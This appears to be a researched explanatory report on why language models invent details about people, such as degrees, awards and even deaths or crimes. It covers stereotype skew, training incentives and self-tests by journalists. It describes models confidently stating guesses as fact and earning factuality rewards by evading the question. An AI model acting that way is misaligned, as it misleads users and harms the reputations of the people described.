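# Prestige and Stereotype Defaults in the Details Language Models Invent About Real People

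## What it means for a model to invent details about a person

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a biography of almost anyone on request. When a model lacks a fact about the person, it sometimes invents one, such as a degree, job, award or character trait. Researchers have asked whether these invented details tend towards famous institutions for people in general and towards stereotypes of gender, race and nationality for particular groups.

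Helen Marsh, a hypothetical engineer, designs storm drains for a county council in the north of England. She studied civil engineering at the University of Bradford, and almost nothing about her is online apart from a staff page and two conference talks. A colleague who has to introduce her at a meeting asks a chatbot for a short biography. The reply gets her profession right but adds a master's degree from Stanford University, where she never studied. The colleague's request did not mention Stanford, and no document connects her to it.

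The Stanford degree is an invented detail, meaning a specific statement about a person that a model produces without support in its input or in any record. Such a statement about a real person is usually false, though it can be true by luck.

### How the sentence gets written

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. For example, after "Marsh earned her master's degree at", a model might give "Stanford" a probability of 12%, "Imperial" 9% and "Bradford" almost 0% (these numbers are illustrative).

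Those probabilities come from training. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, then tune it further to give useful answers. A fact repeated on thousands of pages strongly affects those numbers, but Helen Marsh's degree appears on one page at most. Nothing in the procedure makes the model look up her degree before finishing the sentence, and a plausible university fits the sentence as well as the right one. The detail a model tends to supply when it has no specific knowledge of the person is its default. The model could instead say that it does not know, which is called abstention, but training often rewards guessing over abstaining. This is one reason models do not abstain more.

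Invented details like these are usually called hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. They separate contradictions of a known fact, such as naming the wrong capital of Saudi Arabia, from fabrications that nobody can verify. For private individuals, which category applies depends on who is checking. Marsh knows that the Stanford degree contradicts the facts, but her colleague can find no evidence for or against it.

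A chatbot can answer from memory or with web search. When it answers from memory, the model has only the user's request and the numbers it learned in training. With search, the surrounding software runs a query and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. The model still writes token by token, but it can draw on those pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT has browsing on by default, while many requests through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, do not use it. So the same question about Marsh may be answered with search in ChatGPT and from memory in a recruiter's tool. Search also helps only when the pages contain the missing detail. Marsh's staff page gives her job but not her degree, so a model that has read it must still guess the degree or leave it out.

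### Copied errors and namesakes

A model can make a false statement about someone by repeating an error from a source, without inventing anything. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, which once presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The story was already on the web. If a conference website had wrongly listed Marsh as a Stanford graduate, a chatbot repeating the listing would have made the same kind of mistake, and the remedy would be to correct the website.

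Models also produce false details when they confuse people with the same or similar names. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, sort false personal data into eight types and separate confused identity from fabricated fact. In one of their examples, a model gives the actor Michael Jordan the birthplace of the basketball player. In another, it merges two Senators Grundy into one man who served in the 1830s and again from 1929. They also describe a case that fits neither type neatly, in which Microsoft's chatbot presented Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, as the perpetrator of real crimes he had covered as a court reporter.

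Namesakes can distort a test for prestige defaults, because a model that confuses an obscure person with someone else will tend to describe someone better documented, and so probably more eminent. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) records a model that, when asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, described a New Zealand singer and suggested that the user might be thinking of Kiri Te Kanawa, the famous soprano. Including such cases in a tally of upgraded careers would mean counting mistaken identity as a preference for elite careers. A careful test therefore uses people without namesakes, or at least checks for them.

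A reader usually cannot tell these errors apart from the text alone. Searching for the claim may turn up a page that the model copied. Asking the question several times also helps, because an invented detail will often change from one answer to the next. What Alansari and Luqman call self-consistency detection relies on this. But a model with a strong default can invent the same detail every time. If a model's guess for engineers is nearly always Stanford, ten identical answers are no evidence that Marsh went there.

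### Prestige skew and stereotype skew

Prestige skew means that, across people in general, invented details are higher in status than the true ones, or high-status details appear more often than their base rate. The base rate is how common an attribute is in the real population the person belongs to. If one in 200 British civil engineers has a Stanford degree, the base rate is 0.5%. Stereotype skew means that invented details differ between groups, such as women and men, in ways that match a common stereotype.

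A model can have a prestige default without a stereotype default, or the reverse. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of both female and male engineers in some country are chief engineers. Three models each write biographies for equal numbers of female and male engineers whose rank they do not know.

| | Women given the rank of chief engineer | Men given that rank | Average | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
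| Real population | 10% | 10% | 10% | |
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | Prestige only |
| Model B | 4% | 16% | 10% | Stereotype only |
| Model C | 30% | 50% | 40% | Both |

Model A inflates everyone's rank equally. A study that compared only women and men would find no problem, although most of the people the model calls chief engineers don't hold that position. Model B gets the overall number of chief engineers exactly right, but it understates women's rank and overstates men's, which a study of the total alone would miss. Model C places women well above their true rank but still below men, so a woman's biography could overstate her position and still put her at a disadvantage relative to men.

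Stereotype skew need not involve status. Magnussen and Böhme give the example of a model inferring that Alice is a mother because she is a woman. Many inventions are also unflattering. Magnussen and Böhme list Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no connection with any murder but whom a model described as a convicted murderer. Such cases are weak evidence of how common harmful inventions are. Magnussen and Böhme found few documented incidents, and many of those involved a complaint. People are less likely to complain about a false Stanford degree than about a false conviction, so collections of incidents will undercount flattering errors.

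### Three comparisons

To find a skew, a researcher has to compare the invented details with a baseline. In a known-truth test, the baseline is the person's true record, so the test can show that a particular detail is false and whether it raises or lowers the person's standing. Helen Marsh could run this test on herself in a minute. Running it on thousands of people is harder, because people whose degrees and jobs are on public record are often people the model already has information about, so it has less to invent.

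Comparison with the base rate can show that a model assigns an attribute too often or too rarely across a group. If 30 of 100 generated biographies of British civil engineers include Stanford, the rate is clearly too high, even without checking the engineers' real CVs. The result depends on the population chosen for comparison. Engineers who have biographies written about them are more distinguished than engineers in general, so a model that has learned from published biographies may match the first group while misdescribing the second.

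The third comparison is the name-swap test, which changes only the name or stated gender in a prompt to see whether that alone alters what the model writes. If a researcher prompts the model a few hundred times about Helen Marsh and a few hundred times about Henry Marsh, a steady difference between the two sets of answers must come from the name. The test works even if neither set is accurate. It cannot detect prestige skew, because if both Helen and Henry go to Stanford every time, the two sets do not differ. It also cannot show whether a difference matches one in the world, exaggerates it or has no real counterpart, which requires base rates for each group.

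Most of the research consists of proxy studies, in which researchers use fictitious people to infer how a model would treat real ones. If a user asks for a profile of an imaginary engineer and the model gives her a Stanford degree, the model has made no error, because she has no true degree, but the choice reveals its default. Applying this result to real people assumes that the model uses the same default when it lacks a fact about an actual engineer. That assumption is plausible, but it fails whenever the model abstains or finds the answer by searching.

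### How often current models invent facts about people

Published tests from 2026 show OpenAI's newer models making fewer factual errors, but they don't show how often the models invent details about people in everyday use. OpenAI used to report scores on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. The hallucination sections of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contain no PersonQA result and rely instead on old ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on these than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to error, so the error rates don't represent everyday use, and it does not report results for questions about people separately.

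OpenAI's GPT-5 results from August 2025 are more informative about biographies in particular, though they are now more than a year old. OpenAI used FActScore, a public set of requests for biographies of notable people. Another model, o3, split each biography into single claims, checked them on the web and marked each as true, false or unsure. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies had an error rate of 3.7% from memory and 1.0% with search. If each biography contains 25 claims, that is about one false claim per biography without search and one in every four biographies with it. Earlier models had not improved steadily. From memory, GPT-4o got 5.6% of claims wrong, while the newer o3 and o4-mini got 24.2% and 37.7% wrong. Search lowered those two rates to 5.7% and 5.1%.

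Notable people are the easy case, though. The rate should be higher for someone like Marsh, and a checker that depends on the web could not confirm her degree. Martin Monperrus, a professor at the KTH university in Stockholm, avoided this problem by checking biographies of himself. He is not widely known and has no known namesakes. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), he asked 33 models for his biography through the API between April 2025 and February 2026. Thirteen models made no errors. The other twenty made at least one, and the worst, a small open model called gpt-oss-20b, made ten or more. Later releases were not always more accurate. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors, while GPT-5.1, released between them, made two. The test covers one man and one answer per model, so the ranking deserves little weight. It does show that recent models can write about an obscure person without inventing anything,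 and that many still failed to.

A model can also avoid errors by writing very little. The shortest reply Monperrus received had no errors, and the longest came from gpt-oss-20b. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives a more extreme example from a model trained with a method that rewards accurate claims. When asked about Alexandre Hohagen, the model gave the Greek origin of the name Alexandre, wrote that it had no specific information about the man, and still received a high factuality reward.

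A model's error rate therefore depends heavily on how often it abstains, and abstention varies more between models than knowledge does. OpenAI ran SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on many subjects, without web access. The small models o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini knew about the same amount, answering 24% and 22% of the questions correctly. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and GPT-5-thinking-mini only 26%, because it left about half the questions unanswered. The full-size GPT-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. Its error rate on biographies was far lower, at 3.7%, partly because a biography can leave out whatever the model does not know. A model asked directly where Marsh studied can avoid guessing only by abstaining, so that question probably carries a greater risk of error than a request for her life story.

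The models of 2026 still differ in how often they guess wrongly instead of abstaining. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. Newer versions do not always abstain more. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Two months earlier Anthropic had found what it called a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A reader of Marsh's biography could not tell that a model was unsure of the Stanford degree, since it would be stated as confidently as her job.

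## How a model fills a gap in what it knows about someone

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots what Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, had titled his doctoral dissertation. The chatbots answered from memory, and each gave a different title.

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
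| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The real dissertation | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

All three answers are wrong but plausible. Each title could belong to a dissertation in Kalai's field, each year is within six years of the correct one, and each university has a strong computer science department. Although Harvard and MIT are famous, the example is weak evidence of prestige skew, because Carnegie Mellon is also a leading university in computer science and there is only one answer per model. The example does show that when a model lacks a fact, it usually fills in a typical detail.

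### Why rare facts are hard to learn

Kalai and his co-authors trace invented details to both pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and post-training, when developers tune its answers. Their account of pretraining concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it has to memorise the date from text that states it. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears on so many pages, but a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary.

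Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once helps estimate how many are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species new to her.

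The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays W is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term also falls to about half a point once N reaches a billion. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training data. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

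A model could get around the bound by always abstaining, but it would then be badly calibrated, with a large δ. Errors are therefore unavoidable for a well-calibrated model fresh from pretraining, but the theorem doesn't show whether post-training can remove them.

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. In the earlier version of the theory, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, a fact is any statement that the source documents could contain. That version has no separate notion of truth, as *Innovation* (2026), which builds on it, points out. A model that copied a website's error would therefore not count as hallucinating under that version.

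The proof's more important assumption for degrees and jobs is that every possible answer is equally likely to be right and each person's answer is unrelated to anyone else's. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of universities, because some universities are much larger than others and most British engineers studied in Britain. The theorem therefore explains why a model is likely to get Helen Marsh's degree wrong, but it cannot predict which wrong university the model will name, because that depends on the patterns the model learned.

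### What a model learns before it learns about individuals

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small language models on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. Because the researchers had made up every fact, they could see when a model learned it.

The models first learned how often each university or employer appeared. Their predictions then stopped improving for a while, at exactly the level possible from knowing those frequencies and nothing about any individual. They connected particular people with particular universities only later. This delay grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. One explanation from Zucchet and colleagues is that a model must see several biographies of the same person to learn that the attributes belong to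 that person. If large models learn in the same way, then for someone like Marsh, whom the training text mentions once or twice, a model may only ever learn what is common among people like her.

As soon as the small models began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen, giving particular answers too much probability. This would produce an overall skew only if the same few answers kept coming up. If the overrated university varied from one stranger to the next, the models would make errors with no overall lean.

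Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, found that BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks in sentences, gave a few answers far more often than they were correct. They tested it on 41 kinds of fact, such as birthplace and citizenship, with questions for which every correct answer occurred equally often. The five most common correct answers to each kind of question covered 7.8% of cases on average, while BERT's five most common predictions covered 52%. Its answers were nearly as concentrated as they had been on an older question set in which a few answers really were common, and its accuracy fell from 30% on the old set to 16% on the new one.

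Cao and colleagues then blanked out the subject as well, so that BERT had to complete sentences like "blank was born in blank". For more than half of the kinds of fact, its predictions correlated at above 0.6 with the ones it made when it had the name. So the predictions depended largely on the wording of the question, and the name adjusted them. The wording could also raise accuracy for the wrong reason. On questions about where people had worked, the phrase "used to work in" gave 11% accuracy, while "was born in" gave 40%, because it happened to prompt guesses that matched the most common answers in the old set.

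This known-truth test is the most direct evidence here that a model can have defaults. BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and current models contain far more knowledge, so we shouldn't assume the 52% applies to them. The mechanism is more likely to apply when a current model has no specific information about the person.

### How a name becomes evidence

A model with no facts about a person can still guess from the person's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT for the native language of five French-speaking actors. It correctly gave French for Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. These are reasonable guesses from how the names look, and such guesses are often right, since people with Italian-sounding names frequently speak Italian. BERT may have guessed Marais's language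 from his name too.

To find out how much BERT gained from such clues, Poerner and colleagues removed the questions that contained them. They first deleted questions in which the answer was part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and the accuracy of the smaller version of BERT fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. They then deleted questions about people whose first name or surname BERT already linked to the right language, city or country, and accuracy fell to 20.2%. Personal names thus account for only about two of the nine points lost, but that figure averages over many kinds of question in which personal names play no part. The second step removed 58% of the questions about native language.

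Guessing from names can produce stereotype skew even when the model's statistics are accurate. Suppose Marsh's colleague is Chiara Rossi, who was born and studied in Leeds. If most of the Chiara Rossis in the training text studied in Italy, the best guess for someone with that name is an Italian degree, which is wrong for her. The same guess would systematically make British people with Italian names seem more foreign than they are.

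A model can also associate a name with one particular person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the single word "Donald". The largest version assigned "Trump" a 71% probability of coming next. That probability rose to 99% after "A new report from CNN says that Donald", and it was still 34% when the sentence introduced Donald as the writer's best friend.

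The famous person a model associated with a first name depended on its training data. That version of GPT-2, trained on web pages, completed a news figure's first name with the right surname 45% of the time on average. The original GPT, trained on fiction, did so 5% of the time. A model trained on Wikipedia was better at historical figures than at people in the news. These associations also affected the text that models generated about a name, sometimes unfavorably. When Shwartz and colleagues had the models continue "Donald is a", the GPT-2 models produced more negative text than they did for most other names.

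Newer models can use such associations on request. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, built a system that guesses a person's nationality from a name by prompting a model to recall famous people with the same or a similar name. It uses one prompt for figures such as politicians and scientists and another for sport and entertainment, each requesting up to four real people, and then takes a vote among their nationalities. For "Tanaka", the model might recall the politician Kakuei Tanaka, which would count towards Japan. The system chose correctly among 99 countries 82% of the time, substantially more often than the usual ways of prompting a model for the answer. Models therefore hold a great deal of usable information about namesakes, but this result does not show that they use it unprompted when writing a biography. If they do, they would borrow degrees and careers from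 famous people, which could skew the invented details towards prestige. Inoshita tested only nationality and region.

Changing a person's name does not always change a model's answer. In *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) swapped names in multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as what someone will do after a doctor advises rest. They tested GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Replacing common first names with rare ones had a small effect on how consistently the models answered, and the effect persisted after the models were trained for the task. Replacing male names with female ones had no significant direct effect. But the right answers to these questions do not depend on gender, and few of the questions would invite a stereotype. A name would probably have more influence on answers about someone's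 profession or rank.

### How later training rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it has only such clues, depending on the examples and rewards developers use.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training that continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Some of these examples will ask about facts the model did not learn in pretraining. The model struggles to connect each of these questions with its answer, but it can still reduce its errors by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to be. Kang and colleagues call the model's resulting answer a "blind guess" because it is the same whatever the question.

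They tested this by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, they were still spread evenly for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones half were B and half were C. Both models did well on new questions about familiar topics. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

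The same should apply to biographies. If a developer fine-tunes a model on biographies of professors who are mostly unfamiliar to it, the model may not learn where each one studied. But it can learn which universities such biographies mention, and name one of those when a user asks about Marsh. This extrapolates from the result of Kang and colleagues, who did not look at universities. They did find that a model fine-tuned on ordinary biographies made more false statements, and fewer true ones, as its subjects became less familiar.

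Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain in the same way, but the "I don't know" labels have to be on questions that are unfamiliar to the model. When Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply to new unfamiliar questions. When they put the same number of these labels on questions chosen without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

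Rewards have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average (a quarter of 2 minus three quarters of 3). When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained when abstaining scored 0.

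Many of the tests developers use to judge their models resemble the first arrangement. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for an answer such as "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading rubric, abstaining might still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a model gives Stanford a 12% chance of being Marsh's university, naming Stanford earns 0.12 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

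Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions tell a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and state that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so naming Stanford now scores 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76 on average, and the model does better to abstain. Without such a penalty, guessing scores better than admitting ignorance, even after a search has failed to find the degree.

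### How a small lead becomes a large skew

A model that guesses still has to choose among many possible universities. The choice depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely words over unlikely ones. At temperature 1, the software picks each option with the probability the model gave it. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. As T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely option approaches 100%.

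Suppose a model gives one famous university a probability of 8% and 46 others 2% each, and that these figures match the share of the people in question who attended each one. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares every probability. The famous university gets 0.08² = 0.0064 and each of the others gets 0.02² = 0.0004. The total is 0.0064 + 46 × 0.0004 = 0.0248, so the famous university's share is 0.0064/0.0248, or about 26%.

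| Setting | Names the famous university | Names one of the other 46 | Is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 8% | 92% | 2.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 26% | 74% | 3.5% |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 8% |

At temperature 1, 97.5% of the answers are wrong, but there is no prestige skew because as many people lose a degree from the famous university as gain one. When the software always picks the most likely answer, everyone gets the famous university, even though the model gives the other universities a combined probability of 92%. The model's probabilities for the population are the same in each row.

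The last column shows why ordinary grading favours the skewed result. Always naming the famous university is right 8% of the time, more than three times as often as sampling in proportion to the probabilities. If developers reward right answers and do not penalise wrong ones, a model without specific knowledge scores highest by giving everyone the same famous university. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce the skew even without a low temperature, by concentrating the model's own probabilities on the leading answer.

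Some evidence suggests that post-training changes probabilities in this way. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) asked Llama 2 for random biographies of fictional notable people. The biographies were less varied than those from versions fine-tuned to spread out their answers. Neither result concerns universities, and a request for notable people invites distinguished careers anyway.

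A low temperature can also enlarge stereotype skew. Suppose a model must call each person either "senior engineer" or "engineer", and gives "senior engineer" a probability of 60% for Henry Marsh and 40% for Helen. At temperature 1, the gap is 20 percentage points. At 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. If the software always takes the most likely answer, it always calls Henry a senior engineer and Helen an engineer, which exaggerates a modest difference between groups even if that difference is accurate.

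Real models are more complicated than this arithmetic, because they choose one token at a time and a university's name usually takes several. If 30 of the 46 less famous names began with "University of", that opening would have a combined probability of 60%, and a model that always picked the most likely token would write it instead of "Stanford". The rest of the name would then depend on which university in that group was most likely. The model may therefore name a different university from the one with the highest overall probability.

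### Why the leading guess might be a prestigious one

Temperature can widen a famous university's lead over other answers, but something else has to make it the most likely answer in the first place, or make it appear more common than it is.

The best-supported candidate explanation for prestige skew is that people with published biographies are more distinguished than their colleagues, and so probably more likely to have attended an elite university. A model that learned from their biographies could therefore show the skew even at temperature 1. Experiments by Zucchet and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues support part of this explanation, that models learn typical answers and fall back on them. None of these studies tests whether biographies overrepresent elite universities. That would require counting the universities named in a real training set's biographies and comparing the results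 with where people in those professions actually studied.

The names of elite universities may also be more frequent in text of every kind. Newspapers quote Harvard professors and report Stanford research far more often than they mention the University of Bradford. Shwartz and colleagues note that news coverage also makes some people far more visible than others. Their results for GPT-2 fit the frequency explanation, but they concern surnames, so for universities it remains plausible but untested. If frequency is the cause, a model should name elite universities even for occupations whose published biographies seldom mention them, whereas if the cause is the choice of biographies, it should name them less often for those occupations.

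Preference training is a third possibility, and the least supported. Developers often ask people to compare two answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which one people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score highly with it. A rater who cannot check where Marsh studied might well prefer the biography with the more impressive degree. Kang and colleagues found a related problem. A reward model they had trained to score biographies for accuracy greatly overestimated the scores of those about unfamiliar people. A chatbot trained with it stated true facts 53% of the time, compared with 64% for one trained with a reward model built to score unfamiliar claims low. This shows that a reward model can score unchecked claims too highly, but not that it would score a Stanford degree above a Bradford one, since these reward models were meant to measure truth rather than appeal.

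*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests another link between chatbots and elite universities. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 7,216 short stories in which one character helps another with an everyday problem. Small details, such as a mug or a sweatshirt, tied the helper to a university. Half of the stories used an elite university, such as Yale or MIT, and the other half used a less selective one, such as Wichita State. In some stories, the helper brought up an animal whenever the other character was confused. Helpers from one group of universities talked about otters, and those from the other group talked about octopuses.

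The researchers then had ordinary conversations with the fine-tuned model, in which the user became confused at some point. The model took up the elite-university helpers' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's animal in 21.7%. The design rules out several simple explanations for this difference. The researchers wrote the stories with a placeholder and filled in the university last, so the two groups of characters did not differ in any other systematic way. They also repeated the training with the animals reversed and averaged the results.

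With other animals and different amounts of description, the elite characters always had more influence, but the difference ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. In Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, two training set-ups gave large differences and a third, with a higher learning rate, gave no clear difference (26.5% against 23.3%). The effect extended to opinions. GPT-4.1 favored putting future generations first in 54.8% of its free-form answers when the elite characters argued for that view, and in 21.1% when they argued for people alive today.

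*Story Imprinting* interprets this as a sign that the model represents its assistant, the character that answers users, as similar to people from elite universities. The similarity might be incidental, because the assistant, like many MIT graduates, is an expert on many technical subjects. Or the model might have scored better during post-training when it portrayed the assistant as someone from an elite university.

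The experiment in *Story Imprinting* bears only indirectly on invented facts. The stories supplied the universities, so the model did not have to guess any, and the researchers measured the assistant's own behaviour. A model could treat its assistant as a kind of MIT graduate and still give a British drainage engineer a degree from Bradford. The paper's closest example of an invented degree is an informal observation from September 2026. ChatGPT often answered "MIT" when asked where it would have gone if it had attended university, which is an elite default about the chatbot itself rather than a real person.

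## What people found when they asked about themselves

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began asking it who they were. Some published the answers in columns and blog posts in early 2023, which first raised the question of whether invented details lean towards prestige.

Ethan Zuckerman, an American media scholar, has only a bachelor's degree. He reported in Prospect, a British magazine, that when he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for his biography, it kept giving him a master's degree, usually from Harvard, or sometimes a doctorate from MIT. He called this an "upgrade" and asked a group of friends to try the same thing. Some of their biographies included a MacArthur "genius grant" or another honour that the person had never received. ChatGPT also said that several computer science teachers had won Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel prize in that subject. It gave almost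 everyone a spouse and two children, including people who were single.

Josh Bernoff, in *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, counted 14 false claims in a 142-word answer to the question "Who is Josh Bernoff?" Bernoff, a business writer, studied mathematics at Penn State and then in a doctoral programme at MIT. ChatGPT gave him a classics degree from Harvard College and an MBA from Harvard Business School. It also listed him as a contributor to two newspapers that had only quoted him, and credited him with several bestsellers when he has one. His count is strict, since five of the 14 come from an opening sentence that called him a well-known author, speaker and adviser on strategy and marketing. He left out one inaccuracy that understated his experience as two decades, when it is closer to four.

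The staff of Futurism, a technology news site, had similar results. Maggie Harrison Dupré wrote in *When ChatGPT Writes Bios for People, They're Littered With Fabrications* that ChatGPT invented several prestigious awards and a teaching post at Columbia for the managing editor. According to her own ChatGPT biography, she had studied physics and computer science at MIT, written several influential books and appeared on Forbes' "30 under 30" list. Gary Smith, an economist, told her that the only true fact in his biography was his professorship at Pomona College. The false claims included consulting for the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

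When an editor at Startup Daily, an Australian news site, first asked ChatGPT about himself, it described him as a relatively unknown journalist. A few weeks later he tried a question that another journalist had used, and ChatGPT credited him with books about sea rescues and celebrity secrets, work for GQ magazine and television appearances. He joked that ChatGPT would be a great way to update a CV, because it makes a career "more varied and prestigious than it really is". The wording of the question, a change to the model or chance could each explain the difference between the answers.

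### Explanations for the upgrades

Zuckerman attributes the upgrades to the fact that most biographies online are about impressive people. He applies the same reasoning to family life, since people who mention their families in a biography tend to be happy about them, and few biographies describe someone who lives alone with a cat.

His friends also received glowing biographies that ended with their untimely deaths. Zuckerman attributes this to obituaries, which make up many of the biographies a model learns from. The deaths are useful evidence because the rival explanations for prestige skew do not predict them. If ChatGPT had learned to make people sound more accomplished only because human raters liked impressive answers, it is hard to see why it would also say they had died.

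Gerard Corbett, a public relations executive, had the same experience. He commented under Bernoff's post that ChatGPT had reported his death in January 2021. It apologised when he corrected it, but when he entered his name again, it said he had lived from 1947 to 2014. Tony Polanco writes in *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead* that he also asked twice, and ChatGPT told him both times that he was dead. Someone who compared the two answers about Corbett would have noticed that the date was unreliable, but might have taken the death itself as confirmed.

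Bernoff looked for the causes in his own history. He has written for the Harvard Business Review, and Charlene Li, his co-author on the bestseller, has an MBA and an undergraduate degree from Harvard, the same kinds of degrees ChatGPT gave him. Zuckerman has taught at both Harvard and MIT. For these two men, the model may have picked a university mainly because it often appears in text about them, rather than because it is famous. Harrison Dupré mentions no connection to MIT, but separating the two explanations would take more than one person with no connection to the university a model gave them.

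Zuckerman is also an unusual test case because he has fewer degrees than most of his colleagues. Most people who teach at Harvard or MIT have a postgraduate degree, so it would be reasonable for a model to predict that he had one too if its only information was where he had taught. A model that predicted typical qualifications in this way would overstate those of anyone who got such a job without the usual degrees, even if it had no skew towards prestige.

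The same kind of guess can also leave out a degree that someone really has. The man who writes the language blog Wordorigins.org has a doctorate in medieval English from the University of Toronto. In *Who is the bigger liar?* (2023), he reports that ChatGPT omitted the doctorate and gave him a master's degree in applied linguistics from Edinburgh. It also moved his birthplace from New Jersey to Essex and made him a senior editor of the second edition of the Oxford English Dictionary, which came out while he was in the US Army in Germany. Most of these details would suit a British lexicographer, a reasonable guess about someone who blogs about English words. ChatGPT also gave him an OBE, a British honour that few lexicographers receive.

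Invented awards and invented universities are different kinds of evidence, because a false award can only raise someone's standing, while a false university can raise or lower it. In *Who am I, anyway?* (2025), Arlin James Benjamin Jr. posted a biography of himself that ChatGPT had written some time earlier. It made him professor emeritus at Humboldt State, a California public university that few people would call elite, but it also gave him a national award for creativity research and co-authorship of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use widely. A study would find much more skew in this biography by counting honours than by counting universities.

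Some invented details only appear to improve a person's record, because they replace real achievements with false ones. ChatGPT credited Herb Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford, with testimony before two congressional committees. In *Errors From ChatGPT*, Lin (2023) wrote that he had never appeared before either committee but had testified four other times since 2015, none of which ChatGPT mentioned. The answers were so plausible that he had to ask himself whether he had given the testimony.

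### Inventions that damage a person

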